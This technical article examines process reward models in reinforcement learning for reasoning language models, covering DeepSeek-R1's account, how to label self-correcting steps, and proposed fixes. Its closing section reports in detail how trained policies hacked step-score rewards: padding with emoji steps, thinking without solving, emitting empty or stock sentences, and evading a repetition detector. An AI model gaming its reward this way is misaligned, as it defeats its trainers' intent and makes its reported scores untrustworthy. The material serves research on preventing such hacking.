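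Another problem is that even a well-defined step is hard to judge. DeepSeek's researchers write that automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and that human labeling doesn't scale. Qwen's results from the same month support the point about automatic labels, but they also show that consensus filtering could greatly improve such labels.

The third limitation the paper gives is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. "Inevitably" is stronger than the paper's evidence, which is a citation to a 2022 study of learned reward models by Gao and colleagues, with no example from DeepSeek's own PRM runs. In explaining the rewards for R1-Zero, the same paper says only that a neural reward model "may suffer" from reward hacking. That explanation covers both outcome and process reward models, and the objection about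 retraining also applies to both. Only the difficulties with defining and judging steps are specific to PRMs.

Only the paper's verdict directly describes what happened when the team tried a PRM. The advantages were limited compared with the additional computation it required during large-scale reinforcement learning. This does not rule out that the PRM improved the policy somewhat.

The supplement's description of DeepSeek's training system shows that some of that overhead would come from keeping a learned reward model in GPU memory and running it on every sampled solution. Answer matching and code tests don't need GPU memory. They can take a long time, but the system runs them while the GPUs are busy with other work, which avoids most of the delay.

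### What DeepSeek conceded

In the same paragraph, DeepSeek credits PRMs with a "good ability" to rerank a model's finished responses and to assist guided search, citing Snell and colleagues for the latter. Most of the favorable evidence on PRMs concerned these two uses, so DeepSeek's verdict doesn't contradict it. The verdict is harder to reconcile with the gains from step-by-step training in *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath*, both of which the R1 paper calls "our previous works". But those gains were small, came from much smaller models, and were measured against learned outcome rewards.

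The section also opens with a disclaimer that the team's failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models". Taken with the verdict, this leaves DeepSeek with the fairly modest position that a PRM was not worthwhile for this team, in this training run, at this stage of the technology.

Reranking R1's samples could have added little on the 2024 AIME, the benchmark that DeepSeek emphasized most. According to the supplement, at least one of 64 samples was correct on 90.0% of the problems, and a majority vote already got 86.7%, so a perfect scorer choosing among the samples would have gained only about one problem over the vote. A good scorer could help more on harder problems, where correct solutions are rarer and a vote fails more often. DeepSeek doesn't report trying a PRM on R1's finished solutions.

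### How much the failure shows

DeepSeek's account deserves some weight because its researchers knew the method well. They had helped develop automatic step labels and written the version of GRPO that uses them, so they had good reason to make PRMs work. Companies also seldom publish their failed experiments.

Still, the paragraph leaves out almost everything a reader would need to evaluate the experiment. It doesn't give the size of the policy or the PRM, the source of the step labels, the training problems, or the baseline reward. It also has no training curve and no ablation comparing runs that differ only in whether they use the PRM. The reported result could have come from a PRM trained on noisy labels, a flawed way of turning step scores into advantages, or a real disadvantage of step rewards.

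DeepSeek documented some of its other choices much better. The supplement compares GRPO with PPO on the same task and reports that PPO nearly matches GRPO after one of PPO's settings is tuned, but does considerably worse with the usual default. A team that tested only the default would have concluded that PPO was clearly inferior, which is a reason to be cautious about short reports of failure. It is unknown whether the PRM received a comparable amount of tuning.

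DeepSeek places the failures in the "early stages" of R1's development, without saying whether they came before or after R1-Zero. If the PRM trials came before R1-Zero, the team may have abandoned PRMs without comparing them with the recipe that eventually worked. Papers rarely give the order of the intermediate steps, as Li and Chen (2026) note in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a study of how research ideas change over a project.

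The missing model size matters more in light of the supplement, which reports that early in development the team ran reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME. Their responses grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Only models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. If the PRM trials used the smaller models, training without a PRM was also failing at that size.

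Factors other than model size also mattered. The supplement also reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The base model was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it could not have learned the skill from their published solutions.

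The starting model may matter so much partly because GRPO gets no accuracy signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. With 16 samples per problem, a policy that succeeds 15.6% of the time gets at least one right answer in 93% of groups, compared with 15% of groups for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time. A PRM could still rank failed solutions by how far they got before going wrong. Step scores are therefore most useful when the policy rarely succeeds, and DeepSeek-V3-Base succeeded often enough to learn without them.

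R1-Zero used neither an ORM nor a PRM, so the paper also can't settle which kind of learned scorer is better. It shows that a rule-checked outcome reward was sufficient for problems with checkable answers. Tasks without reference answers, such as judging a proof, would require a learned scorer, and the R1-Zero result doesn't help choose one.

The *Nature* supplement repeats the paragraph on PRMs almost word for word, with no new data, but adds a section on verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer is right. DeepSeek found that fixed rules and a language model that compares an answer with a known reference were both robust against reward hacking. The language model worked particularly well for answers of a phrase or a sentence, and less well for long or open-ended writing. By this account, a learned model can safely contribute to the reward if it has a reference answer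 to compare against, which PRMs usually lack for individual steps.

### The attempt at tree search

DeepSeek's other unsuccessful attempt was Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero used. The method explores a tree of possible moves and concentrates on the branches that look most promising. DeepSeek used pieces of a solution as the moves, and the policy marked these pieces with tags as it wrote. A value model guided the search. The team then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

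The cycle didn't keep improving the policy. Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess position, and when the team limited how far each branch could extend, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and its mistakes affected every step of the search. The supplement gives a reason in its comparison of PPO and GRPO: a model that revises its own reasoning may later contradict what it has written, so it is hard to predict the final result from a partial solution. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels would face the same problem, because those labels also estimate value.

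As with PRMs, DeepSeek concedes that tree search can help at test time when a pre-trained value model guides it. DeepSeek gives no figures for its tree search experiment either.

### Learned rewards in the later stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To produce a model for users, the team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning, used the result to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, fine-tuned the base model again on these and 200,000 other samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. Learned models helped to judge its outputs in some of these stages:

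| Stage | What counted | What computed the score |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Correct answer, use of tags | Programs |
| R1, first reinforcement learning | Correct answer, share of words in the target language | Programs |
| R1, selection of reasoning samples | Correct answer, readability | Programs; DeepSeek-V3 as judge for some problems |
| R1, final reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Same checks as for R1-Zero | Programs |
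| R1, final reinforcement learning on general requests | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Two learned preference models |

The language reward was a small exception to the rule that only results counted, because it depended on the reasoning text. It made R1 easier to read but slightly lowered its performance, which the team accepted. The harmlessness model gave the reasoning and final summary a single score for risky or biased content, so it did not check the logic of each step. The helpfulness model scored only the summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

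DeepSeek plotted only one case of reward hacking, which involved the helpfulness reward model. As training went on, the scores it gave rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. This supports the team's general distrust of learned rewards. But the helpfulness model scored whole responses for human preference, so the curve can't show how quickly a policy would exploit a PRM.

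*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers R1, correctly reports that rules supplied the rewards for reasoning and that learned preference rewards entered only in the last stage. Some other accounts get R1's rewards wrong. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) states that R1 "employs a stepwise reward model" trained on human labels for each step, and describes a critic that cuts off unpromising lines of reasoning. DeepSeek's paper describes neither component. According to the paper, DeepSeek used no process reward model for R1-Zero, reused the same reinforcement learning process for R1's reasoning, and chose GRPO because it needs no critic.

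## What a correct step is when reasoning backtracks

DeepSeek said that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Even where the boundaries between steps are clear, reasoning models make it less obvious what a step score should measure, because they can make an early error, question it, retract it and still reach the right answer. The human labels collected in 2022 and 2023 don't address this problem, because they were based on the assumption that a solution only moves forward.

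### Labels for solutions that only move forward

Uesato and colleagues labeled every step after a major mistake as incorrect, even one that undid the mistake. Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error, so their PRM was trained without labels for corrections. Qwen's consensus filter also used only first errors.

The assumption suited the models of the time. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that models with short chains of thought couldn't reflect on their work, so the steps after a mistake were usually wrong too.

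Some recent work, such as Jia, Fang and colleagues' *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), still treats every continuation of a faulty partial solution as faulty. Their PRM learns from final answers alone, on the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is. They set self-correction aside in the main text and say that a simple transformation extends the method to it. Without that transformation, every step of a solution that recovers from an error would count as correct, so training would teach the PRM to accept the faulty step.

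### One trace under four definitions

Suppose a rectangle has a perimeter of 28 and an area of 48, and the task is to find its diagonal. A reasoning model might write:

1. The two sides add up to 14 and multiply to 48.
2. So the sides are 4 and 12.
3. The diagonal is √(4² + 12²) = √160.
4. Check: 4 + 12 is 16, not 14, so the sides can't be 4 and 12.
5. 6 and 8 add up to 14 and multiply to 48, so those are the sides.
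6. The diagonal is √(6² + 8²) = 10.

A step could count as correct if it follows from what came before (local validity), or only if no step so far contains an error (prefix validity). A scorer could instead estimate the value (the policy's chance of success from this point) or the progress (how much the step changes that value). The values below are invented for a policy that often checks its work and starts with a value of 0.85.

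| Step | Locally valid | All steps so far valid | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sum and product | yes | yes | 0.90 | +0.05 |
| 2. Wrong guess | no | no | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 3. Wrong diagonal | yes | no | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 4. Check | yes | no | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| 5. Correction | yes | no | 0.99 | +0.04 |
| 6. Right answer | yes | no | 1.00 | +0.01 |

Step 3 is a correct calculation with the wrong sides, so it is locally valid even though it takes the solution further from the right answer. Step 4 shows that the guess was wrong, which lets the solution recover. It gets by far the most credit for progress, but under prefix validity it scores no better than the guess. Hard Monte Carlo labeling with eight completions would almost certainly mark all six steps correct, including the wrong guess.

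The definitions also affect which solution is chosen. Suppose another solution stops after the first three steps and answers √160. Let a validity scorer output 0.95 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no". The short solution's value drops to 0 at its last step because it ends there with a wrong answer. Each cell below gives the full trace's score, then the short solution's.

| Definition | Product | Minimum | Last score |
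|---|---|---|---|
| Local validity | 0.039 / 0.045 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Prefix validity | 0.0000003 / 0.002 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Value | 0.36 / 0 | 0.60 / 0 | 1.00 / 0 |

When steps are scored by either kind of validity, no rule ranks the right solution higher, and the product ranks the wrong one higher because it is shorter. Scoring steps by value puts the right solution first under all three rules, but the product and the minimum would still rank it below an equally correct solution without the detour.

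As training rewards, the four definitions would encourage different behavior. Local validity rewards step 3 as much as step 6, so a policy gains little by going back to check an assumption as long as each line follows from the last. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports something similar for a half-billion-parameter model. When trained only on process rewards, the model often contradicted itself and scored 0.22 for the validity of its reasoning, compared with 0.60 when a tenth of the reward came from the outcome. The paper suggests that very fine-grained rewards can encourage reasoning that is locally plausible but inconsistent overall, though a model this small may not be representative.

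Prefix validity does not reward a policy for admitting a mistake. After the error in step 2, every later step scores low, whether it repeats the error or repairs it. A policy could avoid these low scores by reasoning more carefully, but also by exploring less.

Rewarding steps by their value gives credit for recovery, but as a policy gets better at recovering, a wrong step lowers the value less. If the policy always catches guesses like the one in step 2, the value barely falls there, and the reward no longer discourages such guesses. This is a drawback if people have to rely on the reasoning, though it is acceptable if only the answer matters.

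If a progress reward counts gains but ignores losses, a policy can earn credit by making a mistake and then correcting it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by rewarding a step only when the model's confidence in the correct answer exceeds its previous peak. With the values above, step 4 would earn 0.05 instead of 0.35, because the value had already reached 0.90 after step 1.

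### Guesses, dead ends and where to cut

"So the sides are 4 and 12" is a false claim, but "Try 4 and 12" makes no claim, so it can be unpromising but not false. In a solution that Lightman and colleagues printed, GPT-4 looks for an odd number $t$ between 0 and 23 for which $t(t+2)$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. It reduces the problem to finding a number $t+1$ whose square leaves a remainder of 2. It tries $t+1 = 3$, which fails, and then $t+1 = 5$, which works but makes $t$ equal to 4, an even number. It then finds the right answer, $t = 17$. Their PRM was right to accept the whole solution, since none of it is false.

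First-error labels can therefore work when a model explores, as long as it presents its guesses as guesses. Long reasoning traces often don't clearly separate guesses from assertions, and a policy rewarded for separating them might learn to put "maybe" in front of every statement without guessing any better.

Xie and colleagues count a later correction against the step it corrects. This rule settles how to judge step 2 as written above, but not whether an abandoned trial contains a flaw.

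Dead ends raise a different problem, because an approach can be worth trying even if it fails. Ruling out 3 in GPT-4's solution narrowed the search slightly, and OpenAI's labelers would have had to decide whether that counted as progress (positive) or not (neutral). Value handles such cases fairly well in principle, since it averages over what might happen next, so a sensible attempt can score well even if it fails. The rule in *Stepwise Penalization* gives a dead end no reward unless it raises the model's confidence to a new peak. The method is meant to shorten reasoning by discouraging padding, but it would also discourage some useful exploration.

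One response is to give each part of a trace several labels instead of a single score. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces from three reasoning models. Human annotators recorded separately whether each section tries a new strategy, contains an error, is useful, and contains a successful reflection. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and 67.8% of the reflections useless. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for typical reasoning, because the team selected traces that were likely to contain errors. "Useful" also means helping to reach the right answer, which counts against sensible attempts that fail.

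*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) presents PathFinder-PRM, which first looks for errors in a step and then uses the result to estimate how well the step guides the solution. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so someone has to decide how much to penalize a useful mistake.

Where the text is divided into steps can change a label. If steps 2 to 4 of the rectangle trace are treated as one step, it contains the guess of 4 and 12, the check showing that they don't work, and their rejection, so no false claim remains at the end of the step. If a step is the smallest single operation, as *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines it, the wrong guess is a separate step and is an error.

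Simple rules remain the most common way to divide reasoning into steps, according to *PDCR* (2026). *PACR* (2025), for example, starts a new step at each line break or full stop and merges fragments shorter than five tokens into the previous step. Other methods try to find real decision points. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the text according to the model's confidence in the next word, and *PRPO* (2026) cuts where the model is most uncertain about the next token, with a minimum distance between cuts. *Stepwise Penalization* instead uses pieces of roughly equal length, which can separate a claim from its retraction.

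He and colleagues split their traces at blank lines and then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and 16 sections. The grouping makes human labeling manageable, but a section can contain both an error and its correction.

In a small test on the 2024 AIME, the rule for cutting solutions into steps hardly affected how often a PRM chose a correct solution. Yang and colleagues cut the same solutions either at words that signal reflection or at blank lines. Their own PRM chose a correct solution for 16 of the 30 problems with the first rule and 15 with the second, while Qwen's 7B PRM did so for 11 and 10. The test measured only final answers, so the labels of individual steps could still have changed a good deal.

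### Older step scorers on reasoning traces

To see how existing PRMs handle self-correction, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions that all reach the right answer. One set has no errors, and the other has errors that the model later corrects. The table shows how often each PRM judged the solutions correct.

| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 98% | 88% |
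| Skywork, 7B | 93% | 59% |
| *Math-Shepherd*, 7B | 79% | 27% |

Qwen's PRM did fairly well when Yang and colleagues tested it on individual steps, and its errors were mainly incorrect steps that it accepted. It accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. A PRM trained on PRM800K gave nearly the same figures. Training on labels that stop at the first error therefore doesn't necessarily teach a PRM to reject every later step, perhaps because the labels include no examples of later steps.

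PRMs have done worse at choosing among the solutions of reasoning models. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, report that current PRMs do worse than majority voting on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests a PRM trained on a fifth of PRM800K by having it choose among solutions to MATH-500 problems. Its choices were more accurate than a single random sample for five of the six policies. For the sixth, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its choices were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a random sample. A scorer trained only on final answers reached 62.4% with the same policy. These results would be expected if first-error labels work poorly on reasoning that backtracks, although R1-style text also differs from the training data in other ways.

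In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used PRMs to select training data. They had each PRM rank 59,000 reasoning traces from a Gemini model, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on its top 1,000. The fine-tuned model scored 67.8% on MATH-500 with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's selection, 68.4% with a random selection and 77.0% with the selection from Qwen's 72B PRM. The score was slightly higher, at 77.8%, when Qwen's PRM rated only the tidy final response and not the thinking before it.

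Finding errors in long traces is also difficult for general language models. DeltaBench requires models to find every faulty section, not just the first. In results from early 2025, the best model tested, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of only 40.8, and Qwen's 7B PRM scored 29.2. The reasoning model o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o-mini.

Self-correction may be less common than the style of these traces suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five mathematical benchmarks and found that reflection after a candidate answer mostly confirms that answer and seldom corrects it. This makes the problem of defining a correct step smaller in practice, but the study covers only what follows a candidate answer, and a model may abandon many wrong ideas before it reaches one.

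A reflection can also confirm a mistake. In one solution printed by Yang and colleagues, C is a point on the 120-degree arc of a chord AB. The model's output gives angle ACB as 60 degrees, questions that value, and then confirms it, but the correct value is 120 degrees. A scorer therefore can't treat "wait" as evidence that an error has been corrected.

### Scorers designed for backtracking

Yang and colleagues replaced the first-error rule with two rules for labeling the steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake is incorrect. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. In the rectangle trace, steps 2 and 3 would be incorrect and the rest correct. This labeling fits most people's intuition better than any of the four definitions above.

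A reasoning model labeled the training data using the rules. When people checked such labels, they agreed with 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1 but 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. The 7B PRM trained on this data chose the right answer among 64 solutions for 81.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 77.6% for Qwen's 7B PRM. Its F1 on individual steps was 82.8, compared with 76.8 for Qwen's. But the step test used the same definition of correctness as the training data, so the F1 partly measures agreement with that definition.

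An ablation gives weaker support for the new rules. The team trained another PRM only on steps up to the first error, adding solutions to keep the total number of labels the same. With 64 candidates, both PRMs got 79.2% on MATH-500. With 16 or 32, the first-error PRM was slightly ahead. On the 2024 AIME, the PRM trained under the new rules got seven problems right and the first-error PRM got five. Labeling steps after the first error yields more training data per solution, but the experiment doesn't show that it produces a better scorer when data is plentiful.

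Zou and colleagues train ReasonFlux-PRM without a strict definition of correctness. The target for each thinking step combines three scores: its similarity in meaning to the final response, its quality as judged by GPT-4o, and its coherence with the previous step. To score the whole trace, GPT-4o extracts its general strategy, a policy model uses that strategy to attempt the problem several times, and the score is the share of correct answers.

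The similarity score reintroduces the assumption that reasoning moves forward. Its formula compares the thinking step in position $t$ with the response step in the same position, as if both texts had the same number of steps. A final response to the rectangle problem would probably leave out the wrong guess and the check, so step 4 might score poorly even though it saves the solution. The GPT-4o verdict is meant to protect such steps, so the hard part of the definition, deciding when a step that backtracks is correct, is left to GPT-4o.

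Training on the 1,000 traces the method selected gave 84.8% on MATH-500, compared with 78.8% for a set that people chose. When the score for the whole trace had little weight in the selection, the result was 81.2%, so the step scores account for only part of the gain.

Zou and colleagues also added the PRM's score to answer checking in GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reached 94.8% on MATH-500, up from 89.6% with answer checking alone and 92.8% when Qwen's PRM was added instead. But they averaged the step scores into one number per solution before calculating the advantage. A wrong guess and the check that caught it therefore got the same update, so the experiment doesn't test whether the PRM can assign credit to steps.

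### Reasoning state propagation

Reasoning state propagation (RSP), introduced in September 2026, builds recovery into the scorer itself. After each step, the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. The scorer estimates two probabilities for step $t$: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

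$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

For the rectangle, suppose the break probability is 0.9 at step 2 and 0.05 elsewhere, and the repair probability is 0.9 at steps 4 and 5 and 0.05 elsewhere. The six scores are then 0.95, 0.10, 0.14, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.90. The last score is now 0.90 for the full trace and 0.14 for the solution that stops at √160, so it distinguishes the two. If the repair probability were 0 at every step, the full trace would end at 0.08.

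"Unresolved" is a better criterion than "no errors so far", but it requires the scorer to work out which earlier claims the reasoning still relies on. After step 4, the model has withdrawn the sides 4 and 12, and only step 1 still stands. Tracking this is harder in a long trace, where a model may drop an idea without explicitly retracting it, or return much later to a result it had rejected.

There are also few labels for learning about repairs. RSP's step labels come from PRM800K, where labeling stops at the first error, so the scorer has to learn about repairs mainly from final answers. If the scorer gives step 2 a high probability of breaking the solution but the final answer is right, training raises the repair probabilities of later steps. It can also lower the break probability of step 2, which is equally consistent with the right answer. As a check on what the scorer had learned, the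 team had another language model judge about 10,000 pairs of steps. Repair scores were generally higher where that model identified a recovery.

Modeling repair did help. The table compares RSP with a version whose repair probability is always zero.

| Test | RSP | Without repair |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, average accuracy | 74.4% | 73.6% |
| Beam search, average accuracy | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| ProcessBench F1 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
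| Reinforcement learning, average accuracy | 65.4% | 63.2% |

GRPO with answer checking alone averaged 63.0% on the same six reinforcement learning benchmarks, so removing repair eliminated almost all of RSP's gain over it. The team used the step scores only for problems on which all eight sampled solutions failed. It also limited solutions to 4,096 tokens, less than a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's average for a 2025 AIME problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

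The trained scorer also makes less use of earlier states than its name suggests. The influence of one score on the next is $\kappa_t = 1-\alpha_t-\beta_t$. It is 0.9 for an ordinary step in the rectangle example, but its median in the trained model is only 0.092, so raising the previous score from 0 to 1 would typically raise the next by less than 0.1. At that median, a sound step with a break probability of 0.05 would have a repair probability of about 0.86, even though there is nothing to repair. The scorer estimates both probabilities from all the text so far, so at most steps it seems to score the reasoning largely afresh.

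## Reward hacking in training on step scores, and attempted repairs

DeepSeek wrote that PRMs lead to reward hacking but gave no example from its own PRM runs. Other teams have published many examples, several of which result from how step scores are converted into a reward. Some repairs have worked in tests on models of up to eight billion parameters, usually because a check of the final answer limits the reward a policy can get from its steps.

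### Why a sum of step scores pays for extra steps

If the training reward is the sum of the step scores, each between 0 and 1, even a bad step raises it. Suppose one solution has three steps scored 0.9 each and a faulty step scored 0.2, while another has two sound steps scored 0.9 each. The totals are 2.9 and 1.8, so training favors the flawed solution. If the reward is the lowest step score instead, the flawed solution gets 0.2 and the sound one gets 0.9.

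A PRM can be useful for reranking solutions but harmful as a training reward. Best-of-N doesn't reveal the problem because it usually ranks solutions by the product, the minimum or the last of the step scores, and none of these grows with the number of steps.

In October 2024, Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran the comparison that *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* had left out. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model using PPO with answer checking as the reward, then added learned scores to that reward. Their PRM followed the *Math-Shepherd* recipe. The table shows accuracy on MATH when the policy always takes the most probable token (greedy) and when it samples.

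| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Answer checking | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer checking + ORM | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer checking + PRM, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answer checking + normalized PRM, after two passes | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Answer checking + normalized PRM, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Answer checking + PRM with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
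| Answer checking + PRM with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Answer checking + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The ORM made no difference, probably because it only predicts what the answer check already establishes. Training with the plain PRM reward made the policy worse. Asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the policy wrote generic steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. Each emoji step still scored 0.20, and the whole solution received a total reward of 146. A correct answer added only 5, the same as 25 emoji steps, so including the answer check in the reward did not stop the policy from exploiting the step scores.

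The normalized version standardizes the step scores as *DeepSeekMath* did. It looked almost harmless after two passes through the data but had collapsed by the fifth, so a short experiment would have missed the failure.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to limit the total. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

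Here $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. With a threshold of 0.8, the flawed solution in the earlier example gets step rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −0.6, and the sound one gets 0 and 0. Padding can no longer increase a solution's total reward, and a bad step reduces it.

Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. For a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

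When training adds up the rewards from step $k$ onwards, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Each step except the last is thus credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, no matter how many steps follow. For scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the rewards are 0.7, −0.7, 0.9 and 0. The sums from each step onwards are 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0, so the faulty second step gets little credit. Delta does not use the PRM's score for the last step, so a mistake there lowers the reward only if it makes the answer wrong.

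Two more familiar remedies, a fixed penalty per step and averaging over the length, did worse on artificial solutions padded with nonsense or repetition. With either one, some padded solutions still scored higher than the originals.

Clip and Delta together improved on answer checking by 0.9 points in greedy accuracy. The team tested the combination on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and found it better than answer checking in all but one comparison on MATH and GSM8K. The strongest model had little left to gain, and its greedy accuracy on MATH rose only from 83.30% to 83.38% during training. Its sampled accuracy rose from 52.8% to 81.2%, but the starting model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, so much of this gain probably came from fixing that fault.

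### Crediting a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) applied the minimum step score, already used in best-of-N selection, to training. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score as its return, and gives later steps zero. Their reasoning is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, and the later steps can't change the minimum.

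To avoid rewriting the training code, which adds up rewards, PURE first reweights the scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest score gets the largest weight, and the sum approaches that score as the temperature $T$ decreases. At the team's setting of $T = 0.1$, the step scored 0.2 in the earlier example gets 99.7% of the weight, and the four reweighted scores add up to 0.202.

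In one training example, the policy wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. Summing the step scores gave the thinking steps positive advantages (2.54, 1.57 and 0.82) and all the calculation steps negative ones, so the policy would learn to think about the problem without solving it. Taking the minimum instead made all nine advantages negative, with the most negative at the first wrong step. Summing can therefore fail even when the PRM gives faulty steps negative scores, as this one does.

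The team trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One used only the PRM, one used only answer checking, and one used the PRM on all problems plus answer checking on a random tenth. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checking only | PRM + a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
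| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The one-point lead of 49.3 over 48.3 seems to be an arithmetic error. The five benchmark scores listed with the 49.3 have an average of 48.3, so the PRM and answer checking tied. The five-point lead from combining the two on the same model is also weak evidence, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, where the combined method solved nine more of the 40 problems. The 3.8-point lead on Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because four of the five benchmarks contributed to it.

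These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which matters most for the PRM-only version because it didn't stay good. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had answer checking. With the minimum, it was stable for more than 200 steps, but at step 270 the PRM reward jumped and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every PRM-only experiment. Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies exploited the PRM:

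- **Thinking without solving.** Summed scores cause this, and the minimum prevents it.
- **Writing one enormous step.** This happens when training subtracts the other solutions' average step reward at every step, so that a solution with more steps loses more. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps prevents it.
- **Not attempting the problem.** The policy writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores a step without any information about whether more will follow. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

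Answer checking did not prevent reward hacking at every setting. When the team doubled the weight of the PRM rewards, some long, highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check at training step 361. The PRM did not penalize them either, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to solutions detected as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy learned to produce kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

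### Training on a PRM alone

Experiments confirmed that a PRM isn't safe as the only reward, even when training uses the minimum step score. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the 2024 AIME problems with GRPO, without checking its answers. The abstract reports PRM rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines results from two runs that failed in different ways.

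One run used the last score from a Skywork PRM as the reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. To find out how much of the gain was due to style, the team had GPT-4o rephrase the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained, but this doesn't show that reasoning improved, since hardly any answers were right.

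In the other run, the reward was the lowest score from Qwen's 7B PRM. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a scorer trained to find errors does not penalize it.

The low accuracy alone is weak evidence of hacking, because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems whatever reward it is trained on, and the experiment has no control run with answer checking. The large rise in reward without a matching rise in accuracy is better evidence.

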